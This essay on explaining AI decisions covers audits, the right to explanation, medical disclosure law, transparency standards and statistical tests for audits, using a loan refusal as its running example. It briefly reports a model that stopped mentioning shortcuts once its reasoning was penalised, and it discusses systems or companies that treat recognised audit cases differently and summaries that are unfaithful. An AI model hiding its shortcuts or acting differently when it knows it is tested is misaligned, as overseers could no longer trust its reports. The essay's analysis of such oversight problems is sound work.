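More companies may soon have outside auditors. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) told the White House that they would hire one "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. However, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't settle what the auditor may read or publish.

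A recent case shows why those terms matter. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based partly on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The company under examination therefore decided what readers could see, and they have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of its best evidence. Anthropic's reason may be good, and METR's conclusions may well be right.

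The EU code would prevent some of this. Companies cannot retaliate against outside evaluators who follow its rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access they received, so it can find out whether a company gave them too little. But companies still set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and they can go ahead without one if they search early and find nobody qualified.

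A regulator with the power to demand unredacted evidence is a better substitute for public access than an auditor who needs the company's permission, but neither can replace explaining the decision to an applicant who was refused.

The public also needs some way to check the regulator. In California, the incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whether the state handled any of them well.

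## What could justify setting the threshold at one point rather than another?

An experiment can show whether a disclosure helps loan officers catch wrong recommendations, but not whether the bank owes the applicant an explanation that costs money and doesn't change the refusal. Philosophers and judges have proposed several grounds for owing people an explanation, and these don't all support the same threshold.

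### Reasons people can act on

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and challenging mistakes afterwards. A baker who knows how the bank judges applications can pay off a debt before applying, and can point out an error after a refusal. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can neither plan ahead nor challenge a mistake, because nobody tells him the charge or the rules before his execution.

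Vredenburgh holds that an interest supports a right only if the interest is important, widespread and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes. She thinks informed self-advocacy is important enough where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. This covers courts, welfare offices and many lenders, but not a chatbot that suggests recipes, since an unhappy user can stop using it.

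Vredenburgh also explains why people need more than evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family. She concludes that institutions should give people the relevant rule and the reasons for it.

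This requires explaining why a factor matters, which a counterfactual explanation does not do. "We would have approved your loan at another address" tells the baker that the address mattered, but not why the bank thinks it should. If the reason is flooding, the baker can send proof of a new flood barrier. If the reason is that many businesses in the district default, the baker can argue that the bank should not judge one business by its neighbours.

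The main difficulty is that a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one may be too complicated to follow, and writing a different one for each person is expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules and free expert help of the kind caseworkers give welfare claimants. She cites an Australian system that looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

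A reasoning model may have no rule that the bank could describe this way. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are too complex for an accurate general description. She would rule out such systems for high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or withhold something people are entitled to, if people could not learn how to meet the requirements. She allows rougher explanations when an institution is handing out benefits. She also thinks a personal explanation matters less when lenders use different scoring models, since an applicant refused by one lender may succeed with another.

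Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject, among others, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, which is close to what the baker wants. They accept that explanations can be useful, but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The baker might gain more from a good appeals process than from an explanation. But Vredenburgh points out that the two depend on each other, because people who don't know why they were refused can't tell whether to appeal. The objection is therefore stronger against a right to have everything explained than against a right to reasons for a serious refusal.

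The duty might also be owed to the public. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge governing power. On this view, a public authority that used a reasoning model to allocate housing would have to publish its general approach even if no applicant complained.

### When a good record may be enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also trusted convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If patients can reasonably take a drug that nobody understands because it has been well tested, perhaps they can rely on an AI system on the same basis.

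Refusing to use an opaque system when it is more accurate could lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque system misses 5% of cancers and a more understandable one misses 10%. A hospital that chose the understandable system would miss 50 more cases among 1,000 patients with cancer. Some writers on medical AI have therefore called a general preference for understandable systems a "lethal prejudice".

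Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend that preference in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They think designers have a reason to build systems clinicians can understand, because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate systems they cannot understand. The accuracy that matters is that of the doctor and the system together. In the example, the opaque system detects 950 of the 1,000 cancers, but if doctors act on only 80% of its warnings, they treat 760 patients. The understandable system detects 900, and if doctors act on 90% of its warnings, they treat 810. These numbers are invented, and doctors might also follow an understandable system more readily when it is wrong, as some readers of AI explanations do.

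A system's good record also counts only for the task it was tested on. One neural network trained on hospital data predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger, because the prediction was accurate only for patients who received the usual care.

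This limits how far reliability can replace explanation for reasoning models, which people use for medicines, taxes, recipes and much else. If a company has tested its chatbot on thousands of questions about combining medicines, the error rate would probably help a user more than pages of reasoning. Without such a test, the company has no record to show users. The bank is in an even weaker position, because it never learns whether the businesses it refused would have repaid. Even from an excellent record, the baker could not tell whether the bank had got this application wrong.

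### Should we ask more of AI than of people?

A human loan officer might refuse the bakery, cite its cash flow, and never realise that the address had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced their judgments. In one experiment they describe, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the new opinion all along.

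Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who are asked for their reasons choose a cause that seems plausible. The answers people give are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Weak cash flow is a very plausible reason to refuse a loan, so a loan officer might well cite it whether or not it made the difference.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this bleak reading. It re-examines the 1977 paper's best-known experiment, in which people explained their choice of stockings, and argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not help the baker, who needs to know the causes.

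Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use the limits of human self-knowledge to argue against expecting more transparency from AI than from people. When a judge explains a sentence, we expect to hear which considerations mattered, not to see a record of the judge's brain activity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask for something similar from AI, such as the weight of each factor or the change that would have altered the result. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that they would have got the lowest price if they had done no more than a tenth of their driving at night.

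Zerilli and colleagues worry that holding AI to a higher standard than people would keep useful systems out of the fields that need them most. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee proposed that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be deployed unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Few human decision-makers could pass that test. Zerilli and colleagues would base the standard on the stakes of the decision, whether a person or an AI system makes it.

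Reasoning models produce human-sounding reasons so easily that it is harder than it was in 2018 to defend asking no more of AI than we normally get from people. The bank's misleading summary would meet that standard, because it is about as good as what a sincere but mistaken loan officer would have said.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, to argue for a stricter standard for AI. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing. That explanation doesn't help people trying to prevent another crash, because they need to know that the design depended heavily on a single sensor.

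They add that software is far easier to inspect and change than a brain. People also design the software, so they bear more responsibility for what it does than for what another person decides. And the reasons for some networks' outputs may be impossible to express in ordinary language. An image classifier, for example, might rely on a strange combination of pixel colours, so a tidy account of what it "saw" might be false.

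These are good arguments for giving engineers and investigators access to a system's design, but much weaker arguments for showing users more. The passengers on Flight 610 needed someone competent to find the weakness before take-off, and giving them wiring diagrams would not have helped.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives a different reason for treating AI more strictly than people. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from person to person, and we have had a long time to learn where they go wrong, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. The law probably already forbids a loan officer's prejudices, but a model might disadvantage people through a pattern nobody has thought to look for. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and we had observed it for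 a long time. For now, a bank that replaces its model every few months keeps losing whatever experience it gained with the previous one.

Part of the public demand for explainable AI may rest on a mistake about people. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Bonezzi and colleagues think we tolerate unexplained human decisions because we wrongly believe we understand them. This could be a reason to ask less of AI, but it could equally be a reason to ask more of judges and recruiters. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

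The best argument for holding a model to a stricter standard than a loan officer is that a model is much easier to test. The bank can run the baker's application through the model 100 times with different addresses, but it cannot ask a loan officer to forget the application and start again. If an easy test would reveal a material factor, the bank has little excuse for not running it. This argument does not justify also requiring the model to produce a longer or more detailed account of its reasoning.

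### What a patient would want to know

Medicine has an older standard for how much to disclose. *Case Comment* (Dorotheou, 2015) describes the case of Nadine Montgomery, whose son was born with cerebral palsy in 1999 after complications during delivery. Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a risk of about 9–10% that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her doctor's policy was not to tell women like her about this risk, because most who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. So Montgomery was not told.

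In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor should have told a patient about a risk, because doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The medical profession's own customs do not determine what doctors must disclose.

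Much of this carries over to reasoning models:

- The reader's needs set the threshold. A bank that hides the effect of the address because applicants would complain is behaving like the doctor who expected requests for caesareans.
- More text is not always better. The court said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information".
- People may decline the information. A patient can choose not to hear about the risks, and a user can leave the reasoning closed.
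- Exceptions have to stay narrow. A doctor may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to steer the patient's choice. A company could likewise remove dangerous instructions from a summary, but not a doubt that might put customers off.

The rule about the particular patient could matter a great deal for chatbots. If a user mentions kidney disease and later in the conversation asks about two medicines, a warning that most people could ignore becomes material.

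However, a patient is about to make a choice, while the baker learns of a decision the bank has already made, and so needs grounds to challenge it more than a list of risks. A doctor is also supposed to act for the patient, whereas the bank's interests may conflict with the baker's. And doctors generally know the main risks of a treatment from training and research, but the bank did not know that the address mattered until an employee ran the model without it. If the bank had to disclose only what it already knew, it would benefit from not testing.

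The word "material" also has a different meaning here. In *Montgomery* it refers to what a patient would find significant, whereas a material factor in a model's answer is one that changed the answer. A strange formatting detail might change an answer without mattering to the reader. A patient might care that a model never considered their allergy, even if considering it would not have changed the advice. The *Montgomery* test would therefore include some things that did not change the answer.

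Most importantly, the court distinguished assessing the options, which it treated as a matter of professional skill, from discussing them with the patient. It required doctors to disclose the risks and alternatives, but not every thought that led to the recommendation. The analogy therefore only weakly supports publishing raw reasoning, but it strongly supports telling the shop owner in the earlier tax example that the model may have misread a rule, because almost anyone about to file a tax return would want to know that.

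The judges considered several objections, including that doctors are short of time and that the new test would make court cases less predictable. They replied that the law must require even hurried doctors to pause for the conversation, and that some unpredictability was acceptable for the sake of protecting patients. Their more basic answer was that "respect for the dignity of patients requires no less". A chatbot company's staff cannot talk with each of its millions of users, but the chatbot already does, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for the company than for doctors.

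### Weighing the benefit against the cost

*Montgomery* leaves a designer with many borderline cases. A simple cost-benefit rule gives more definite answers. Disclose an item when:

chance that it prevents a mistake × loss avoided > cost of disclosing it

Suppose that disclosing a doubt costs €3, mostly in the reader's time, and has a 2% chance of preventing a mistake.

| Mistake | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost | Disclose? |
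|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tax return | €5,000 | €100 | €3 | Yes |
| Wasted ingredient | €1 | €0.02 | €3 | No |

The break-even loss is €150 (€3 ÷ 0.02). The same doubt can therefore be worth showing to the shop owner but not to someone cooking dinner.

The 2% is the hardest part to estimate. It might consist of a 10% chance that the answer is wrong, a 40% chance that the reader then notices the problem, and a 50% chance that they act on it correctly (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02). If nobody notices, the benefit is zero, however serious the mistake. Disclosure can also cause mistakes. If a warning saves two readers in 100 from a bad answer but leads three to reject a good one, and each mistake costs €5,000, the warning costs readers an average of €50 each. Readers also have limited attention, so ten warnings that each pass the test alone may fail it together.

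The calculation doesn't account for who bears each cost. The bank pays to explain a refusal, but a wrong refusal costs the baker money, so a bank that counted only its own money might never explain its refusals.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can also be unfair to a few people. Suppose the bank would have to spend €3 on an explanation for each of 10,000 applicants to prevent five wrongful refusals, each costing the applicant €5,000. The explanations would cost €30,000 and save €25,000, so on this method the bank should not give them. Vredenburgh's test could give a different answer, because she asks whether each person could reasonably reject the arrangement. The five could object that they lost €5,000 each so that the bank could save €3 per applicant.

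Some wrongs can't sensibly be priced. If the address stands in for ethnicity, the bank has wronged the applicant even if another bank offers the same loan the next day and the financial loss is nearly zero. One explanation can also expose a problem that affects many others. If the bank has wrongly refused 600 businesses at a cost of €5,000 each, the total loss is €3 million. Even a 0.01% chance that one applicant's complaint would put this right is worth €300, which would be left out of a calculation about that applicant alone.

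The rule is most useful for everyday users, who usually bear the loss themselves and can ask for more detail. It can help a designer choose between a warning about tax and a warning about garlic. It could also help a bank decide what to add to an explanation for affected people, but it is a poor way to decide whether those people get an explanation at all.

### When openness does harm

All these grounds assume that openness at worst wastes time and money. Nguyen (2022) argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that it can also do harm. Nguyen builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". Similarly, a penalty that Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning led the model to stop mentioning many of the shortcuts it took.

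Nguyen argues that public scrutiny can change what experts do as well as what they say, because they start to avoid anything they cannot justify to outsiders. For years the website Charity Navigator rated charities largely on how little they spent on administration. Donors easily understood this measure, so charities cut that spending, sometimes until they could no longer work effectively. A bank that had to justify every factor to every applicant might similarly drop a useful but complicated measure of risk and keep a crude one that sounded fair.

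Nguyen also points out that information its audience cannot use is available only in a minimal sense. An economist who uploads spreadsheets that only other economists can read has not told the public much. Sending the baker 4,000 words of raw reasoning would be similar. Scrutiny by other experts distorts an expert's work less than public scrutiny does, which is a reason to give auditors more information than the public gets.

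Even true and readable information can mislead. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that transparency can be manipulative even when it doesn't exploit people's weaknesses. On the view Klenk prefers, influence is manipulative when whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. A company that tested several summaries and kept the one users trusted most would fit this description, even if every sentence in that summary were true. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) also objects to treating transparency as only a question of how much information to reveal, and draws attention to its disciplinary power. An applicant who learned that the bank wanted a monthly surplus of €3,600 might put off hiring a baker they needed in order to reach it.

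Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency. Nguyen thinks it is most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be biased or corrupt and those watching them are careful and well-intentioned, and most harmful when skilled and honest people answer to careless or hostile outsiders. The bank has money at stake and has already given a misleading reason, so it has a weak claim to be left alone. These objections also don't give the bank a good reason to hide the effect of the address. It could disclose that effect in one sentence that it has tested and that the baker can use.

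## What would a usable standard contain?

The bank could tell the baker about the address in one sentence, but the baker needs some assurance that the bank tested properly and left out nothing important. A usable standard would define how to check this, precisely enough that a company could fail the check. The most specific existing document comes from the IEEE, an international engineering organisation.

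### The IEEE scale

IEEE 7001-2021 sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It covers chatbots as well as robots, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The table gives the levels for users as quoted in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024). The last column is an estimate of how a current chatbot that shows reasoning summaries would do.

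| Level | What users get | Chatbot with reasoning summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "barely or no transparency" | Does better than this |
| 1 | "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation" | Yes, on its help pages |
| 2 | "interactive training material" | Partly: it can teach users about itself if they ask |
| 3 | "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity" | Yes: the summary |
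| 4 | The same for "activity in a given situation" | Yes: users can ask what it would do if the facts were different |
| 5 | "a continuous explanation of the behaviour", adapted to the user | Arguably: progress updates, reworded on request |

The chatbot scores near the top of the scale, which would have surprised the people who drafted it. *IEEE P7001* (2021), their account of the draft, describes a care robot that could answer "why did you do that?" or "what would you do if I fell down?" Such explanations were then beyond the state of the art in robotics, but language models now produce them easily. An assessor awards a level by checking whether the required feature is present, so a button that returns plausible but false explanations still meets the requirement.

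IEEE's definition of transparency is stricter than this check because it requires information to be truthful and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. The bank's summary should therefore fail for omitting the address. But the levels don't measure truthfulness, and an assessor who read only the summary would probably award level 3. The drafters saw part of this problem and disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or the system should interpret the log for the reader, since an interpretation can introduce errors.

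The same product can score much lower for another group. Level 4 for accident investigators requires a log of the reasons for the system's high-level decisions. A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep such a log, although the reasons in it may be unfaithful. A bank that uses Claude has only an encrypted copy. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, as *IEEE P7001* concedes.

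Designers have trouble applying the scale. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 of them about two scenarios from the draft standard, one of which was a lender's credit scoring system. Each designer judged whether one of the levels the draft recommends for these scenarios (1, 2 and 3) was appropriate. Four said it was, half said it was only under certain conditions, and about a third said it was not. One software engineer asked himself whether he had met level 1 and replied, "Nope, can't answer that question." The sample was small and most of the designers worked in France, but this is a serious complaint about a standard whose levels are supposed to be testable.

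### What NIST and ISO add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to requiring faithfulness. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for systems that need to explain themselves:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons.
- Meaningful: the intended readers understand them.
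- Explanation accuracy: the explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only where its designers meant it to and when it is confident enough.

Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy because a system can make a correct decision and still explain it wrongly. Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should also say when it can't answer reliably, which an account of its reasoning may not reveal. A bird classifier given a photo of an apple, for example, should report that it found no bird. A chatbot that admits it has no reliable information about two medicines may help a user more than one that explains a guess at length.

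The principles do not set a minimum level of explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues deliberately allow different measures of it, because a fully detailed explanation can be useless to its readers. That flexibility is sensible in a research report, but a company could pick a lenient measure and declare its own summaries accurate.

*Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025), which is also a European standard, lists kinds of information that people might need about a system. Its headings cover the system's social and environmental context, design, models and data, including dataset maintenance. A shared vocabulary helps an auditor compare two suppliers, but none of the headings concerns whether the explanation of a single answer is true. A separate ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability, TS 6254 (2025), sets out what users, auditors, regulators and the subjects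 of decisions want from explanations.

Our bank could complete every heading in the ISO taxonomy, provide an IEEE level 3 explanation and endorse all the NIST principles, and the address could still stay hidden. This would violate the principle of explanation accuracy, but none of the three documents sets a test that is guaranteed to reveal the violation.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) offers a different graded scale, based on what users understand. At level 3, they can form a faithful but approximate picture of how the system works. At level 4, the picture must be accurate, and developers have to test this with end users. Level 4 could be very hard to reach with raw reasoning, since the readers in Levy and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance.

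### Drafts for the AI Act

European standards bodies are writing more specific documents. Part 2 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers transparency and will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The requirements matter most because a company can be found not to meet them. Part 1, on logging, entered its enquiry stage in May 2026, according to CEN. The public could comment on Part 3, on human oversight, until 7 October, according to DIN, the German standards institute. A related draft, ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), is scheduled for publication in June 2027.

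The AI Act gives these documents some legal force. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, published by Ingenieros.es, reports that in October 2026 the EU cited its first such standard on quality management for high-risk systems, EN 18286. A well-run quality system could help the bank find the effect of the address, but it does not test the letter to the baker.

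Outsiders have limited influence on what the drafts will require. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman asks the European Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work. Outsiders also have to pay to read the documents. ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the transparency taxonomy, and the German edition of the human oversight draft starts at €105.20.

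### Six candidate rules

Drafters who wanted to measure what the existing documents leave unmeasured could choose from at least six rules.

| Rule | What the tester checks | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the raw reasoning | Whether the display matches everything the model wrote | Anyone, for an open-weight model; otherwise an auditor with access to the company's servers |
| Publish an audited summary | Precision and coverage in a random sample | An auditor who can read the raw reasoning |
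| Disclose every material factor | Whether the explanation names each input that changes the result | Anyone who can run the full system many times |
| Readers must detect errors at a set rate | How many planted errors readers find, and how many false alarms they raise | Researchers independent of the company |
| Grant access by role and stakes | Whether each kind of reader receives what the rule promises | A regulator, using test accounts |
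| Supply evidence that stands without the reasoning | Whether the evidence is real and supports the answer | Anyone who knows the subject |

Publishing the raw reasoning is the easiest rule to test, because a computer can compare the published text with what the model generated. Its drawbacks are that competitors could copy the reasoning and that some passages could be dangerous to publish. A company could also satisfy the rule by training its model to write less reasoning, since even an empty text would count as complete. Or it could have the model write a rough draft and then a cleaner version, and publish only the second. The rule would therefore have to cover everything the model generates before its answer.

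An audited summary takes longer to test. If an auditor needs half an hour to compare each summary with its reasoning, 299 cases take about 150 hours. Companies could also game the audit with vague summaries. "I considered the applicant's financial position" is true, and a lenient auditor might accept that it covers falling sales, a large debt and a lease that is about to end. The standard should count a factor as covered only if a reader could name the fact from the summary and tell whether it helped or hurt the application. Even then, the audit would not reveal an influence that the model never wrote down.

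### Evidence without the reasoning

In an example from Anthropic's developer guide, Claude found that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A reader can check this without seeing Claude's reasoning. 21 × 51 is 1071 and 21 × 22 is 462, so 21 divides both numbers. Since 51 is 3 × 17 and 22 is 2 × 11, they share no factor greater than 1, so no number larger than 21 divides both 1071 and 462. The answer would still be right even if the hidden reasoning were confused or false.

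Computer-checked proofs and software tests work the same way. For the question about two medicines, the equivalent is a passage from the official leaflet. A tester would sample answers and check that the evidence exists and supports what the model wrote. Checking costs very little when a program does it, and much more when a pharmacist does.

A company could game the rule by attaching many impressive but irrelevant references, which readers tend to trust if they don't open them. It could also cite only sources that support the answer. For software, somebody other than the model has to supply the tests.

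The rule is weakest for predictions, since the bank can't prove that the bakery would have defaulted. The bank can still show which data it used and what would have changed the result, but then it is back to disclosing material factors.

### Changing one input

To find out whether a factor is material, a tester changes one input, leaves the others alone and runs the model again. One run of each version is not enough. Suppose the model approves a certain application half the time whatever the address is. The chance that two runs disagree is:

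0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

A tester who ran each version once would see the result change half the time, even though the address had no effect.

Repeated runs reduce this risk. If the model approves the two versions at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the tester runs each version *n* times, the standard error of the difference is:

√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) ÷ *n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ÷ *n*)

When the input has no effect, chance produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time. The table shows the size of 1.96 standard errors when both approval rates are near 50%.

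| Runs of each version | Difference that chance would rarely exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 percentage points |
| 100 | 14 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 percentage points |

If changing an applicant's address raised approvals from 15 to 80 in 100 runs, the effect would be easy to detect. The 3.7-point effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found might not be detectable even after 1,000 runs on one application. Auditors can find small biases like this by comparing many applications, so a standard needs one test for the bank's applications as a whole and another for individual refusals.

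The standard must also set the number of runs. If the bank had to disclose only the effects that chance could not explain, it could do ten runs, find a 40-point difference and dismiss it as noise. Testing many inputs can also make chance differences look like real effects. If the tester tries ten inputs that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will appear to have an effect. The tester should retest any apparent effect with fresh runs before the bank has to disclose it.

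The changed application also has to make sense. If the tester raises the bakery's years in business from five to eight but leaves its founding date alone, the contradiction itself may affect the model's decision. When two factors are each enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, so the tester has to change inputs in pairs as well, and ten inputs can form 45 pairs.

Testing ten inputs with 100 runs each, plus 100 runs of the original, takes 1,100 runs. At 5,000 tokens a run and an assumed price of €10 per million tokens, that costs €55. Testing every pair of inputs adds another €225. A bank can afford this for a business loan, at least for a sample of its refusals, but it is too expensive for a request such as a recipe.

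The easiest way to game the rule is to leave an awkward input off the list, so the regulator should choose the inputs and include details that might reveal ethnicity or religion, such as names and addresses. Chatbots are harder to test because a conversation has no list of inputs. The tester can delete one sentence of the user's message at a time, but then has to decide whether two answers differ in meaning. "Safe to take together" and "ask a pharmacist first" clearly do, but many pairs will be less clear.

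### Testing the reader

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps people catch mistakes. *Notice and explanation*, part of a 2022 blueprint from the Biden White House, recommended assessing explanations through research such as user testing. A standard could go further and require that explanations enable readers to detect, say, 70% of planted errors.

The experiment by Lim and colleagues provides a method for testing whether readers can find errors in reasoning. The researchers planted errors and checked each one by hand. Readers had to find the faulty step and then choose the type of error from five options, three of which were decoys, so general suspicion was not enough to score well. But the researchers could use only 27 of their 140 candidate problems, because they needed ones that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six layouts. Those problems may be easier than the ones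 people need help with.

Estimating a detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 judgments (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²), and more if each person makes several. A company would have to pay for the test again after any major change to its display. It could raise its score by recruiting experts or by planting obvious contradictions, which readers notice far more often than missing steps. It could also add so many warnings that readers reject everything, so the standard would need a limit on false alarms. Even a fair test will probably overstate how many errors users catch in practice, since people who know they are looking for errors tend to be more alert than, say, a tired loan officer doing routine work.

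A single rate for all products would make little sense. The rule suits tasks where readers can check the answer, such as arithmetic, but it gives the baker almost no protection against an omitted address.

### Access by role and stakes

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes tiered access to hidden reasoning, where different people see different amounts of it, as do Davies and Bearman. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), distinguishes staff who use a system's advice, people affected by the decision, and auditors, each of whom may need a different level of detail.

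*IEEE P7001* would base the level for each group on an assessment of the possible harms. In its example of a hospital cleaning robot, the designers also have to justify leaving out the higher levels. A standard for reasoning models could borrow this requirement. A company that shows users only an answer would then have to explain in writing why that is enough.

A regulator could test tiered access by applying for it as a hospital, a researcher and an ordinary customer, then recording what it received each time and how long it took. The main burden is vetting applicants. Companies could technically comply while still limiting access by approving only friendly auditors, taking months to reply, or putting nearly everyone in the lowest tier.

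One objection is that vetting doesn't keep everyone out. The copyists who gained access through Anthropic's research and start-up programmes would try to get in through a tier for researchers too. Contracts and supervised reading rooms would reduce the risk but slow access.

Critics who worry about inequality can cite a survey of 400 people about generative AI in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026). Only 28% of end users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The paper cites Suresh and colleagues (2021), who attribute this kind of gap to power, since people with technical knowledge design the explanations. Tiers could make the gap permanent by giving the most transparency to the groups that already have the most. However, the survey measured people's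 impressions, and most of the end users came from a paid online panel, so it does not show what any group needs to make good decisions.

Smith and colleagues, however, argue for several kinds of transparency, designed around the people who are worst served now, rather than a single uniform standard. They found that all three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, which supports tiers that differ in form but give equal protection. For example, the baker could receive far less text than the auditor and still have a stronger right to a true reason.

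### How many cases must an auditor check?

Suppose the bank wants a certificate that its refusal letters omit no material factor. An auditor draws refusals at random, tests the inputs for each one and compares the results with the letter. If a share *p* of all letters have an omission, the chance that one random letter is clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent letters are all clean is:

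(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The auditor wants a bank with too many bad letters to have at most a 5% chance of passing, which is what 95% confidence means here. If "too many" means 5% or more, then:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The auditor therefore needs 59 clean letters. For a limit of 1%, *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. Dividing three by the limit gives quick approximations of 60 and 300. At €55 a letter, running the model costs €3,245 for the smaller sample and €16,445 for the larger one, before the auditor's fee and any repeat tests.

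A rule that allows no omissions also fails many good banks. A bank with omissions in only 1% of its letters has a 55% chance of passing the 59-letter test (0.99⁵⁹). The auditor could instead check 93 letters and allow one omission. A bank at the 5% limit would pass about as often as before, but the bank at 1% would pass 76% of the time.

The standard must prevent the bank from retaking the test until it passes. At an omission rate of 5%, the bank has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-letter test on a single attempt, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The auditor should register each attempt in advance and publish the failures.

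### When clean samples mislead

The formula assumes that each letter is an independent random draw. Suppose the auditor takes 59 letters from three branches, and the letters from any one branch are either all clean or all faulty. The auditor then has only three independent observations. If 5% of branches are faulty, the chance of seeing no problem is 0.95³, or 86%.

Omissions can also cluster in a small group of people. Suppose the letters hide the effect of the address for every refused applicant in one district, which accounts for 2% of refusals. The bank still has a 30% chance of passing the 59-letter test (0.98⁵⁹). An auditor who suspects this should draw a separate sample of 59 from each district, but can do so only for groups that somebody has thought to list.

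Deliberate failures are worse, because if a company recognises the auditor's requests and handles them more carefully, even 10,000 clean cases are no evidence about the rest. So the auditor has to choose cases from decisions the bank has already sent out, or disguise the test cases.

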